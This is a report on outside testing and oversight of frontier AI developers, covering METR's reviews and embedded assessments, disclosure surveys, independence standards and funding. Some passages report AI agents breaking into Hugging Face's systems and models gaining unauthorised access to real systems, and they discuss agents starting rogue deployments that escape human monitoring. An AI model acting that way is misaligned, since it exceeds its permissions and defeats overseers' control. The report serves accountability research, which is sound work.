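Before OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model, it tested how dangerous a malicious user could make the model by training it further. OpenAI did this training itself and measured the results in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. It asked outsiders to review its methods rather than repeat the experiment because, according to its *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), few organisations outside the major AI companies have the infrastructure and expertise for such work.

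The reviewers were METR, the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang. They read an early draft of OpenAI's paper and a description of its training data, and spent an hour questioning its authors. They also saw preliminary results from another model, so they could suggest improvements before OpenAI ran the final experiments on gpt-oss.

METR (2025) describes the review's scope as intentionally narrow. OpenAI accepted recommendations only if they were relevant to catastrophic risk, concerned additional tests or better ways of drawing out dangerous abilities, and were feasible within 14 business days. METR did not assess whether OpenAI should release the model.

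#### The recommendations that OpenAI adopted

METR paid particular attention to a test of laboratory troubleshooting. An earlier OpenAI model, close to the company's threshold for "High" capability, had beaten experts on three of four biology tests but not this one, so a small error in it could have changed how OpenAI classified a model. METR asked for extra checks, and OpenAI reran all the models on a corrected version of the test because an earlier version had overestimated their performance.

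OpenAI also added training data that more closely resembled the test, to bring the experiment closer to a worst case. It reported separately how often the model failed because it refused to answer, and stated the money, skill and data it assumed an attacker would have.

#### The recommendations that it rejected

In the gpt-oss model card, OpenAI lists three recommendations that reviewers had marked as urgent but that it didn't adopt:

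- Reviewers wanted OpenAI to let the model make several attempts in every test and keep the best one. OpenAI had already tried this in some tests and expected little benefit from rerunning the rest.
- Reviewers suggested dropping the laboratory test from its criteria because it was an imperfect guide to real-world risk. OpenAI replied that the test measured something its other tests didn't, and that removing it would leave a major gap.
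- Reviewers wanted to know how far an open model could fill the gaps left when closed models refuse dangerous requests. OpenAI said that closed models rarely refused the harmless substitute tasks used in its tests, so the comparison would reveal little.

These reasons are plausible, but readers can't fully check them, since the first and third rely on OpenAI's unpublished experience with its own tests.

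It's also hard to say how much of the advice OpenAI took. OpenAI counts 22 recommendations and says it acted on 11, including 9 of the 12 urgent ones. METR says it made 17 recommendations, 6 of them urgent. Even if the other reviewers' five recommendations were all urgent, the total would be 11, not 12, so the two organisations must have counted or labelled some differently.

OpenAI and METR also disagree about one urgent recommendation, to give clear criteria for classifying a model as High capability. OpenAI lists it as implemented, while METR considers it only partly addressed. OpenAI first replied that it makes such decisions by a "holistic process". When METR raised the subject again, OpenAI said that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry, but it didn't share the thresholds, the reasons for them or how it had registered them.

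This is a serious omission. The reviewers helped OpenAI measure the model's abilities more accurately, but they didn't see the equivalent of an acceptance test's pass mark, so they couldn't check whether a given measurement should have led to a different decision.

### METR's assessment of four companies

A review of a developer's report can miss risks that the developer never wrote about. In February and March 2026, METR did its own assessment of how Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use AI agents internally. It asked whether those agents could start a "rogue deployment", in which agents run autonomously without any human's knowledge or permission.

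The companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models, along with non-public information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored them, and how fast AI was progressing. METR wrote a private report for each company. Each company then decided which of its non-public information METR could disclose, and METR wrote a public report covering all four. METR concluded that the agents plausibly could start small rogue deployments but couldn't make them highly robust against attempts to stop them.

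No company had the right to approve the public report. METR sent the companies a draft a week before publication and made minor edits for accuracy or to add information. METR considers this arrangement a meaningful improvement on earlier ones.

METR acknowledges that the pilot wasn't designed to hold companies robustly to account. A company could leave silently at any time before it approved the use of its information. Companies could also redact or anonymise anything non-public. METR mentioned redactions only when it judged them highly relevant to its conclusions, so the report omits some interesting supporting details without notice.

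METR also sometimes left unflattering claims out of its own writing when it considered them neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, and it tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. It explains that its work depends on good relationships with them.

Letting companies leave silently is probably the most serious weakness. A company that expects a bad assessment has the strongest reason to leave, and the public would never learn that it had taken part. If outsiders agree to this term, they should at least publish the number of companies that started. METR's reluctance to compare the four companies also limits what buyers can learn, since they might want to know which one manages its agents best.

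### Embedded assessments

The four-company assessment relied mostly on what the companies chose to send. In an embedded assessment, outsiders usually work in the developer's offices. In *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026) point out that inspectors already work on site in banking, nuclear power, and food and drug manufacturing.

They argue that on-site access matters most for risks from a developer's internal use of AI. These risks depend on which tasks staff give to agents, what the agents have permission to do and who is watching them. A developer could build a copy of this setup for outsiders to test remotely, but the real setup changes all the time, and outsiders would struggle to verify that the copy was accurate. On site, outsiders can compare what the developer tells them with what they see, and ask about any discrepancies.

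#### The costs

Outsiders with this much access will see many trade secrets, some by accident. Charnock and colleagues suggest that the developer supervise them, lend them company computers, and keep them away from work unrelated to the assessment. The developer could also bar them from joining a competitor for some time after the assessment. Some senior bank examiners in the United States, for example, must wait a year before taking paid work from a bank they examined.

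Working on site can also reduce the risk of a leak, because sensitive material stays on the developer's premises. Leaks are a realistic concern. METR reports that attackers stole one of its access keys for public models in 2026 and later probed its systems, though it believes they reached no sensitive information.

The developer also faces legal risks. A court could order the outsiders to hand over their records, as a US court ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a consultant's report on a security breach. As long as embedded assessments are voluntary, companies that allow them take on a risk that rivals can avoid by refusing. Charnock and colleagues propose rules for handling such orders, but they accept that companies will have to bear much of the risk, because an assessment that could never embarrass the developer wouldn't provide much assurance.

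Finally, embedded assessments take a lot of time. The developer has to vet the outside evaluators, set up their access and answer their questions. The burden on the evaluators may be greater, because they are scarce and those working inside one company can't test another's models at the same time.

#### The pilots

Outsiders completed three short exercises of this kind in 2026:

| When | Where | Who took part | Purpose |
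|---|---|---|---|
| March | Anthropic | One METR employee for three weeks | To test part of the company's monitoring of its own agents |
| July and August | OpenAI | Two METR employees and one Redwood Research employee for six days in total | To investigate an incident |
| October | OpenAI | One METR employee and one Redwood Research employee for three weeks | To test the company's monitoring of its own agents |

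Charnock and colleagues report that the March exercise found several weaknesses that Anthropic hadn't known about, and METR says that the October exercise also found new weaknesses at OpenAI. Outsiders found these problems, but the developers' own staff might have found them too if they had spent three weeks looking.

The second exercise followed an incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes an attempt to understand how the agents had behaved. Charnock and colleagues explain that the investigators couldn't question the model involved or directly access relevant data about OpenAI's infrastructure. The investigators also had so much material that they had to leave substantial parts of the analysis to AI agents, which were often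 unreliable.

The investigators benefited from asking OpenAI how it had put together the data and from requesting a fuller set of transcripts when the first set had gaps.

Preparing material for an outsider can reveal errors too. In July 2026 Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests for cases in which its models had gained unauthorised access to real systems, and reported three incidents. In August, while assembling transcripts for METR, Anthropic noticed a set that its search had missed. It scanned these and found a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic might have found it later, or not at all, if METR hadn't requested transcripts.

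#### The September commitments and what followed

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that every leading AI company give outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", and said that Anthropic would do so whatever the others did. Sam Altman of OpenAI made a similar commitment. Charnock and colleagues report that Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft expressed general support. The AI Evaluator Forum endorsed the idea in its open letter.

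Anthropic was the first developer to give evaluators this access. *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 15 October 2026) announces that a METR team had begun to receive it, and that SecureBio and Accenture were also working with the company as evaluators. The METR team has six members, according to the Japanese editor Akinai Kanehiro (2026). Anthropic gave the team company hardware, a place to work and nearly the same access as its own risk assessment staff, and it can't veto publication of the team's risk analysis.

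OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors on 16 November, including METR and Apollo Research. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the arrangement doesn't provide the employee-level access that Altman had promised. He thinks it may still satisfy the weaker pledge that companies made in the White House accord. The level of access matters to anyone relying on these assessments, because an "embedded" team could be free to look wherever it wants or limited to answering a few questions chosen in advance.

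Charnock and colleagues recommend continuous assessments, with detailed public reports at least every three months. They also recommend that the developer name a senior employee to respond to the findings, and that serious unresolved concerns go to its board. Without such a procedure, a developer could host an excellent assessment and not act on the findings.

### What developers let outsiders publish

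The public learns only what the agreement between the developer and the outside assessors allows. OpenAI has published part of its standard terms, which require assessors to get written approval before they publish. Results from an unreleased model and the terms of the contract are confidential. OpenAI says that it reviews publications for confidentiality and factual accuracy, and that payment never depends on the results.

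The terms of METR's work have varied a lot:

| Published work | What the developer could do | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| Review of OpenAI's gpt-oss tests, October 2025 | Withhold approval | Required METR to remove one passage |
| Review of Anthropic's pilot report, October 2025 | Review the text before publication | Changed nothing |
| Review of Anthropic's report on Opus 4.6, March 2026 | Redact or veto | Had METR reword one minor issue |
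| Review of Anthropic's section on automated research, May 2026 | Redact or veto | Changed nothing |
| Assessment of four companies, 2026 | Withdraw silently, or redact its own information | Had some details removed |
| Assessment of AI research at Anthropic, November 2026 | Redact non-public information | Removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative |

The passage OpenAI removed compared an early draft of its paper with the published version. METR had used the comparison to show how OpenAI responded to METR's request for clear criteria, the only urgent recommendation that METR considered unfinished. OpenAI regards its drafts as confidential. METR says its conclusions didn't change, but readers lost some evidence on the point where the two organisations disagreed most.

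Even an unused veto over publication may lead outside reviewers to soften their criticism. METR said in its March and May reviews that it wanted future agreements to let developers remove sensitive information but not block publication. The November assessment followed that principle.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence that METR considered most informative, to avoid helping other developers move faster. METR had the right to disclose these redactions, and it published a table of the important evidence that it could and couldn't discuss. METR also says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another expert might have read it differently.

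Deeper access can therefore make a report harder for the public to check, which is the problem that Buck called evidence-laundering.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which came out of the same visit, METR agrees that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Anthropic had reason to dislike the second finding, and METR published it despite working closely with the company and depending on it for access.

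METR can't make Anthropic act on its findings. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, objects that METR has too few staff, is too close to the company, and has only authority that Anthropic could revoke. The November review is some evidence against the view that METR is too close to criticise Anthropic, but it doesn't answer the objection about authority. Unlike a bank supervisor, who can order a bank to change its practices, an embedded evaluator can only report what it found and hope that the company, its customers or a regulator will respond.

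## Surveys of how often outside testing happens and what companies do with it

Most of the published case reports describe companies that chose to cooperate with METR. Surveys cover many more companies, so they can show how common outside testing is and how often companies visibly respond to bad results. But nearly all these surveys count what companies disclose, which may differ from what they do.

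### Which companies let outsiders test their models

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that aims to reduce large-scale risks from technology, compares leading AI companies about twice a year. For its *AI Safety Index* (2025), staff collected evidence on eight companies up to November 2025.

The Future of Life Institute found that OpenAI had named nine outside testers of GPT-5 and that Anthropic had named two for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Google DeepMind paid outsiders to test Gemini 2.5 Pro but didn't name them. xAI said that outsiders had tested Grok 4 but didn't name them either. Z.ai named an academy that belongs to China's industry ministry. The institute found no mention of outside testing by Meta, DeepSeek or Alibaba.

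The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers nine companies, with evidence up to 3 June. Four of them had named outside testers of their flagship models:

| | Anthropic (Claude Opus 4.7) | OpenAI (GPT-5.5) | Google DeepMind (Gemini 3.1 Pro) | Meta (Muse Spark) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testers named | 1, the UK AISI | 7 | 3 | 8 |
| Deepest access | Pre-release version, with its written reasoning | Version without safety training or filters | Version with safety filters off | Version without safety training or filters |
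| Longest continuous access | Not stated | 2 to 3 weeks | 2 to 3 weeks | Not stated |
| Pay | Not stated | Offered to all testers, though some decline | Yes | Not stated |
| Publication of pre-release results | By the tester, after company review and possible redaction | By the tester with OpenAI's approval, or in OpenAI's own report | In Google's own summary | Terms not stated |

Z.ai said it hadn't commissioned any independent tests, and xAI, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Mistral hadn't named any testers.

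Buyers can't judge how independent testers were from the number a company names. Meta named the most testers but disclosed the least about the terms of their work. OpenAI told the institute that METR and the British and American government institutes had no financial ties to it, but it didn't say the same of Apollo Research, SecureBio or Irregular. OpenAI gives testers free use of its models and doesn't regard this as a financial incentive. Google said it checks testers' independence and never makes payment depend on their conclusions.

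Meta said outside testers finished their work before its staff began using Muse Spark widely, while OpenAI said they finished only after broad internal use of GPT-5.5. Outside tests of GPT-5.5 therefore came too late to prevent any harm from its early use inside the company. Google acknowledged that it made very minor changes to Gemini 3.1 Pro after testing it and didn't mention them in the model's published summary.

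Google said it doesn't log or keep the questions that outside testers enter. OpenAI offers the same on request but can't always provide it before a model's release.

None of the nine companies had disclosed an independent review of its own dangerous-capability tests for its flagship model. METR has published reviews of Anthropic's work, but they covered models earlier than Claude Opus 4.7. A comparison of one model per company can miss outside work on earlier models.

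Outside evaluators' freedom to publish remains in dispute. Reuters reported in October 2026 that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what evaluators can publish because they worried about trade secrets, according to Stan (2026, *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says*).

### How the index grades companies

The institute's staff gathered public documents and sent each company a 35-question survey, which five of the nine answered in 2026. The staff then gave the evidence to a panel of seven experts, who awarded letter grades in six areas, such as risk assessment. The experts decided for themselves how to weigh the evidence, and the institute averaged their grades.

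Outside testing is graded as part of risk assessment, along with internal tests and rewards for people who report flaws. Meta named the most testers but got a D+ in that area, while Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C+.

The institute acknowledges that it can't verify companies' official reports and has to assume they are truthful. Its results can also change because a company stops answering its survey. In 2025, everything it knew about xAI's outside testers came from xAI's survey response, including that one of them had more than five weeks of access. xAI didn't respond in 2026, and its entry on outside testing is now almost blank, so it's unclear whether the company still uses outside testers.

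Two broader counts avoid the survey problem by using published documents. One of them, *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?*, covers 519 evaluations cited in 75 reports on leading models, and 68 percent of those evaluations were internal. The same few outside evaluators appeared in different developers' reports, and some received funding from developers whose models they helped evaluate. But a count of evaluations gives a quick benchmark run the same weight as a three-week investigation.

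Outside testing seems even rarer for AI agents, at least in public. The University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds* reports on a study of 30 chat, browser and workflow agents, 23 of which had no published data from third-party tests. For 25 of the 30, the developer disclosed no internal safety results. Some of these agents may run on models that outsiders have tested, but those tests wouldn't cover the tools and permissions the agent adds.

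### What test reports leave out

To judge a developer's result without rerunning the test, a reader needs to know how the developer ran it. In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) looked for these details in reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. These were among the most detailed reports of spring 2025, so other companies probably disclosed less.

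The researchers checked each benchmark on chemical or biological risks against STREAM, a reporting standard that McCaslin had helped write. For most benchmarks, two of them independently judged whether the report satisfied each criterion fully, partly or not at all. All three then settled any disagreements, by majority vote if necessary, and invited the companies to object.

At least one report satisfied 16 of the 23 criteria in full or in part, but no company satisfied that many on any single benchmark. The best-documented benchmark satisfied 11 of the 20 applicable criteria for o3, 11 of 23 for Claude Opus 4, and 5 of 19 for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

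No report satisfied the other seven criteria. For example, none gave a sample question, a full account of elicitation, or the results that would have disproved the developer's conclusion. An outsider with only these reports couldn't have repeated the tests exactly or compared the scores with a pass mark. But the companies published the reports before the standard existed.

The details of a test can change what its score means. OpenAI reported that o3 and its older model o1 both scored 59 percent on a virology test that asked them to pick one correct answer. SecureBio, which made the test, later gave both models a version that required them to select every correct answer. On that version, o3 scored 44 percent and o1 scored 35 percent. The easier version may have hidden a real increase in ability.

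Google compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Google models. When Reed and colleagues added published scores for human experts, the model beat the experts on three of six tests and plausibly matched them on the other three. The experts had taken a harder version of the virology test, so that comparison favors the model. Even so, readers couldn't tell from Google's report that the model was performing at around expert level.

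If a company withheld a detail for security reasons, the researchers still counted it as reported if a third party had attested to it.

#### The terms of the test

Outside testers also omit information from their reports. In *Audit Cards*, Staufer, Reuel and colleagues (2025) read 20 evaluation reports on leading AI systems, published by developers and outside organisations from 2023 to early 2025. They scored each report on nine kinds of information, giving 0 for nothing, 1 for a minimal account and 2 for a comprehensive one. They assessed only how much the reports disclosed, not the quality of the tests.

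The average score was 0.86. The reports scored highest on the limitations of the test (1.30) and what it covered (1.25). They scored much lower on the testers' access and resources (0.35), and most often omitted how the developer had chosen and paid the testers (0.15).

Outside organisations wrote seven of the 20 reports, and all seven scored zero for information on how testers were selected and paid. Only three reports gave even minimal information on this, and all three came from developers. Readers of the outside reports would therefore have struggled to judge whether the testers were independent, even if they were. METR's later reports describe its access and publication terms in detail, so at least one tester has improved its reporting.

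#### The subjects nobody covers

For *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (2025), Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues read 186 reports that developers had released with their models and 248 sources that developers and outsiders published later. They scored how thoroughly each covered seven subjects, including bias, privacy and environmental impact. A document got 0 for a subject it didn't cover, 1 for a vague mention, 2 for results with little explanation and 3 for enough detail to understand the evaluation. A second person independently scored 390 items to check the scoring.

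Developers scored 0.77 on average and outsiders 2.64. This comparison exaggerates the difference, because the researchers found outside sources by searching for evaluations of each subject, and kept only peer-reviewed papers and public leaderboards. A paper about bias will almost certainly describe its bias test, while a developer's report gets zero for every subject it skips. The study also left out the work that the UK AISI, METR and Apollo Research do with developers, which mostly concerns other risks.

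The most common omission was the working conditions of the people who label training data and screen harmful content. Only 8 percent of developers' reports mentioned these conditions, and outsiders had published almost nothing on them either. Outsiders can measure a model's bias by asking it questions, but to check what a company pays its contractors or how much electricity it used for training, they have to start with the developer's records.

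Developers have also become less open about environmental impact. The average score on this topic fell from 2.25 for the four models released in the third quarter of 2022 to 0.18 for eleven models released three years later. This is probably a choice, because companies had shown that they could report the figures. One of the ten developers Reuel and colleagues interviewed said the environment had become "a touchy subject" and that companies didn't want to look bad.

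### Whether companies respond to bad findings

A company could allow outside tests, let the testers publish everything, and then ignore the results. In *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published by Harvard's Belfer Center in November 2026, Stephen Casper and three colleagues looked for public evidence of what companies did with the results.

They collected 449 evaluation reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations had published between March 2023 and August 2026. They then narrowed the findings to those that seemed to call for a response:

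| Findings | Number |
|---|---|
| All distinct findings about leading AI models | 1,120 |
| Adverse findings about an identifiable model or developer that might pose a credible safety hazard | 211 |
| Adverse findings that also met the criteria for significant risk | 179 |
| Significant-risk findings with an adequate public response from the company | 25 |
| Significant-risk findings without one | 154 |

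By this measure, companies failed to respond adequately in public to 86 percent of the significant-risk findings.

The researchers took their idea of a hazard from the companies' own published safety frameworks, so a company can't easily object that the researchers invented the standard. They also set the criteria for significant risk in advance, which matters because Casper, writing with Brundage and colleagues, had already argued for stronger outside audits. But someone still had to judge whether a finding was adverse and whether a response was proportionate, and other researchers might have judged differently.

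#### What counts as a response

A company's response counted only if it was a specific mitigation, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access, and was proportionate to the finding. The company also had to document the response publicly and explicitly attribute it to the outside finding.

Suppose an outside tester reports that a simple trick gets a model to explain how to attack a power grid. Under these rules, the company's possible reactions would count as follows:

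| What the company does | Does it count? |
|---|---|
| Adds a safeguard that blocks the trick and publicly credits the report | Yes |
| Adds the same safeguard and announces it without mentioning the report | No |
| Adds the safeguard and tells only the tester | No |
| Thanks the tester publicly and promises to look into it | No |
| Explains publicly why the finding is wrong and changes nothing | No |
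| Does nothing | No |

The model is equally safe in the first three cases, but only the first counts. The fifth case may be reasonable, since outside testers make mistakes too. The 86 percent figure therefore measures how often companies fail to account publicly for a finding, not how often they leave a problem unfixed.

#### How many problems companies might have repaired

A simple calculation shows how little the figure reveals about repairs. Companies gave an adequate public response to 25 of 179 findings, or 14 percent. If they publicly credit the outside finding for only half of their repairs, the share of problems they repaired is:

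0.14 ÷ 0.5 = 28 percent

If companies credit outside testing for a quarter of their repairs, they repaired 56 percent of the problems, but if they credit it for only 14 percent, they repaired all of them. The study's results are consistent with both.

Companies have several reasons to repair a problem quietly. Publicly crediting a critical report confirms that the product had a fault, which might draw attention from customers, journalists and lawyers. Describing a new safeguard in detail could help people get around it. A developer may also fix several weaknesses in one update without tracing each to the person who found it. One developer whom Reuel and colleagues interviewed said that companies hesitate to highlight their own risks.

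But companies can gain good publicity by announcing a fix, especially if a respected institute found the problem. If they had repaired nearly all of these problems, they would probably have announced more of the repairs. The true share repaired is probably well above 14 percent and well below 100 percent, but nobody has measured it.

The true figure could be below even 14 percent, because a safeguard that a company has announced might not work. The UK AISI couldn't properly test the final configuration of GPT-5.5 before release, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026). The public had to rely on OpenAI's word that the configuration was effective. A company might also credit an outsider for a change it had already planned, so the credit doesn't prove that the outside test caused the change.

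The choice of findings could bias the result in either direction. If a tester reports a problem privately and the developer fixes it before release, the problem may never appear in a public report, and the study would then miss some of the most successful outside tests. OpenAI says that some evaluators, including government institutes, prefer to keep their full findings private. But developers can also stop testers from publishing embarrassing results, which the study would also miss.

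Some companies also had little time to respond. A finding from August 2026 was less than four months old when the study came out.

Buyers are better off if a developer fixes a problem secretly than if it doesn't fix it at all, but they can't tell which has happened. A buyer who reads that a model gives dangerous advice, and finds no response from the developer, has to assume the problem remains or pay for a new test. The 86 percent figure is therefore a serious criticism of the companies even if they fixed most of the problems.

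#### Whether policymakers respond

The Belfer Center team also looked for signs that findings had influenced policy. It found such signs for 40 of the 211 adverse findings (19 percent), but only one case involved binding action.

This count has a similar weakness, because an official may act on a finding without citing it. But binding action usually leaves a public record, so the researchers are less likely to have missed many cases. Companies could therefore ignore almost all of these findings without a government forcing them to respond. The researchers compared AI evaluators with oversight bodies for food, drugs, energy, transport and finance, and concluded that formal procedures for responding to findings, fixing faults and checking the fixes could make AI companies respond more consistently.

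### Why the case reports look better

The case reports seem more hopeful than the study. Anthropic corrected parts of its sabotage report after METR questioned it, and OpenAI said it had acted on half of the reviewers' recommendations about gpt-oss. Both can be true because they measure different things.

First, METR's reviews mainly changed documents and tests. Anthropic's correction made its report more accurate but didn't make the model safer. The Belfer Center team counted only changes to the model, its safeguards or people's access to it, so it wouldn't have counted a corrected report. A company may find it much easier to rewrite a paragraph than to retrain a model or delay a launch.

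The companies in the case reports had also agreed to answer questions, while an academic who finds a fault in a public model may have nobody to write to. The 449 reports include such academic work, so we should expect a lower response rate.

If private exchanges keep some fixed problems out of published reports, the problems that do get published will tend to be those the developer couldn't or wouldn't fix.

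Kalkar and colleagues say that independent evaluation relies on the goodwill of a small group of companies. Those companies are least likely to cooperate when a finding is expensive to act on.

Researchers could find out how many problems companies quietly repaired by repeating the original tests on current models, much as the engineering colleges in Gujarat rechecked the auditors' readings. Retesting a random 50 of the 154 findings would be enough to estimate the share of problems still present to within about 11 percentage points. Some of the models are probably no longer available, and a problem might have disappeared for reasons unrelated to the outside report, but the retests would at least show whether the dangers remained.

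## Who counts as independent, and what the law requires

In most of the world, a developer may decide whether outsiders test its model, choose the testers, and ignore their findings. Evaluators have tried to limit this control by publishing their own standard of independence. The European Union and a few US states now require some outside assessments or license the people who carry them out.

### The conditions that evaluators set

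The AI Evaluator Forum is a network of organisations that test AI systems. It published a standard called AEF-1 on 4 December 2025, according to Transluce's *Governance*. AEF-1 covers one evaluation at a time, and the evaluator fills in a checklist, as METR did for its assessment of four companies. The forum's open letter about embedded evaluators, published on 18 September 2026, lists five conditions that AI companies should accept when they let evaluators work inside them.

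The table compares the two, using the summary of AEF-1 in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* and the passages that Bak-Coleman quotes.

| Part of independence | AEF-1 | Open letter |
|---|---|---|
| Ownership | The developer has no organisational or financial control over the evaluator, which discloses any stake a competitor holds in it | No leading AI company owns or governs the evaluator |
| Pay | The same rule on financial control | No pay that depends on the findings, no other significant business with the company, and funding that survives unflattering findings |
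| Past and future employment | The evaluator discloses whether its staff currently work for the developer or a direct competitor | The evaluator discloses and reduces conflicts of interest, with no specific rule on jobs |
| Choice of method | The evaluator controls the scope and methods, with enough time and computing power | The company doesn't retaliate against reasonable methods |
| Access | At least open-ended questioning of the model, and ideally a view of its internals | The same access as the company's own highly privileged staff, and no retaliation for unflattering conclusions |
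| Publication | The evaluator controls how it presents the results | Full editorial control, apart from time-limited redactions to protect trade secrets, customers, privacy, security and public safety |

The letter bans some arrangements that AEF-1 only requires evaluators to disclose. If a rival company owned the evaluator, for example, the letter would disqualify the evaluator, while AEF-1 would require it to disclose the ownership and leave readers to judge how much that mattered.

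The letter also asks each company to host several evaluators, let them publish their disagreements and give them direct contact with the board. A lenient evaluator would be easier to spot if a stricter one had examined the same system.

The Forum's members wrote these rules for themselves. Transluce founded and chairs the Forum, and is now assessing OpenAI. SecureBio, which is working with Anthropic, helped write AEF-1. New professions often start by writing their own rules, but an evaluator has an interest in writing rules it already meets.

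### Gaps in the standard

In November, Bak-Coleman (2026) argued in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* that many of the Forum's members belong to the same network as the AI companies, connected by investors, charities and staff who move between them. People involved in the Forum replied by pointing him to AEF-1, and in December he published a second post on what he considers its loopholes.

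#### Recent jobs and job offers

AEF-1 asks whether evaluation staff "simultaneously work for the system provider or its direct competitors". The wording supports Bak-Coleman's objection, because someone who left the developer last month or is about to join it can truthfully answer no. By comparison, the scientific journal PNAS treats an author's competing interests as relevant if they occurred in the 48 months before submission.

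He gives three examples. One evaluator on METR's November assessment of Anthropic was discussing a job with the company. A contributor to METR's assessment of four companies had recently left OpenAI, one of the four. A co-author of a Transluce report that covered GPT-4o had previously consulted for OpenAI.

AEF-1 also has a broader requirement that evaluators disclose "potential conflicts of interest relevant to the evaluation", and a job offer from the developer is clearly relevant. Bak-Coleman's source for the job talks is the disclosure section of METR's own assessment, so METR seems to have disclosed them even though the checklist has no question about them. But a general requirement depends on evaluators recognising their own conflicts, which they could overlook more easily than a direct question. The Forum could easily fix this by asking about the past four years and about any job under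 discussion. Banning such people from evaluations would be much more disruptive, because so many qualified evaluators have worked for AI companies.

#### Rivals and relatives

AEF-1 bars the developer under test from controlling the assessor but doesn't expressly bar control by the developer's competitors, who might gain from a harsh result. Bak-Coleman's example is Goodfire, which OpenAI chose as an assessor in November 2026. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in 2025. If Anthropic still holds that stake, AEF-1 requires Goodfire to disclose it. Bak-Coleman doesn't claim that Anthropic controls Goodfire, and the investment doesn't show that it does.

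The open letter would stop a rival from owning or governing an evaluator but might still allow a small investment. American heart specialists compromise when they write treatment guidelines by letting a panel member with ties to a competing manufacturer join the discussion but not vote on the affected recommendations.

Bak-Coleman also thinks AEF-1 is too relaxed about family and friends. It covers shares held by an evaluator's spouse, but he imagines a case in which the evaluator's sister runs the company, and none of the checklist's specific questions would reveal this. An evaluator who took the general duty to disclose conflicts seriously would probably report it.

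#### Future access

A company could meet every condition in AEF-1 during an evaluation and then never invite the evaluator back. Bak-Coleman argues that the standard can't address this threat. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* supports the point, noting that AEF-1 applies to a particular evaluation and assumes the evaluator already has enough access.

That paper also covers 12 African evaluation projects from 2022 to 2025. Some teams designed their own tests but relied on others for computing power, funding or access to models. None of these teams was more than partially independent by the paper's criteria. The paper describes a similar division of work in a 2025 test of AI agents by government institutes. Kenya's institute wrote tasks about fraud and translated test data into Kiswahili, but no record shows that it ran any of the models.

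The open letter goes further than AEF-1 by asking companies not to retaliate, but an evaluator that isn't invited would find it hard to prove retaliation. Letting someone other than the developer choose the evaluator would be safer.

#### Donors with stakes in AI companies

Some evaluators avoid company money by taking money from charities. Bak-Coleman points out that some of the billionaires behind those charities also invest in AI companies. AEF-1's rule on control covers only the developer, so it doesn't exclude an evaluator whose main donor owns a large share of that developer. According to Bak-Coleman, it also doesn't require the evaluator to disclose the donor's stake.

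He expects defenders to reply that some donors have moved their shares into charitable vehicles and that former employees have sold theirs. He answers that the public may still distrust the arrangement, and compares it to a charity funded by oil investors that pays for oversight of oil companies. Moving shares into a foundation also doesn't remove the financial interest if the foundation keeps them, because its budget still grows with the value of the AI company.

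Bak-Coleman documents connections, but not a case in which a donor changed a finding. Any bias could go in either direction, since many of these charities want to prevent an AI catastrophe and may prefer evaluators who expect one. Disclosure would at least let readers consider both possibilities. METR's own policy has a sensible test for this, which is whether a reasonable outsider who knew all the details would trust the assessment materially less.

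### Who should pay

#### The developer

A developer that pays for its own evaluation can hire a different evaluator if it dislikes the result. Kalkar and colleagues compare this to credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks paid agencies to rate their securities, and a bank that didn't get the top rating from one agency could go to another. Investors relied on those ratings, and the securities lost their value when the housing market collapsed.

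The letter bans pay that depends on the findings, but that only partly solves this problem because an evaluator on a fixed fee still wants the next contract.

#### Donors and governments

An evaluator funded by donations does not depend on its customer for money, but Tech Policy Press calls donations unpredictable and too small to support the work on a larger scale. The donors' own holdings could also create a conflict of interest.

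Government funding is larger in principle, and the evaluator doesn't have to please the developer to get it. But taxpayers bear the cost, and a government may want its own country's companies to do well. Kalkar and colleagues also warn that political changes, budget restrictions and salary caps could weaken a public body that licenses evaluators. These could also weaken government testers, who have to compete with AI companies for staff. The Pentagon's weapons-testing office is legally independent, yet it lost about half its civilian posts in eight months.

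#### A pooled fund

Companies could instead pay into a common fund that chooses and pays the evaluators. Tech Policy Press proposes that leading AI companies start one voluntarily, with initial funding through the Frontier Model Forum. Such a fund could start soon, but any company could stop paying, and the Forum is the industry's own association.

Meta's Oversight Board, which hears appeals against the company's decisions on users' posts, shows the limits of a voluntary fund. Meta put $130 million into an irrevocable trust, and the trust rather than Meta employs the board's members, but the board still depends on Meta to add money to the trust.

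Kalkar and colleagues want a law that makes AI companies pay for independent evaluation. In the United States, public companies must already pay fees that fund the regulator of their auditors, and drug companies have paid towards the government's review of their products since 1992. Under the proposal for AI, one body would license evaluators, known as independent verification organisations. A separately governed administrator would collect the fees, assign an evaluator to each company and pay for the work. Evaluators couldn't sell advice or repairs to the companies they assess.

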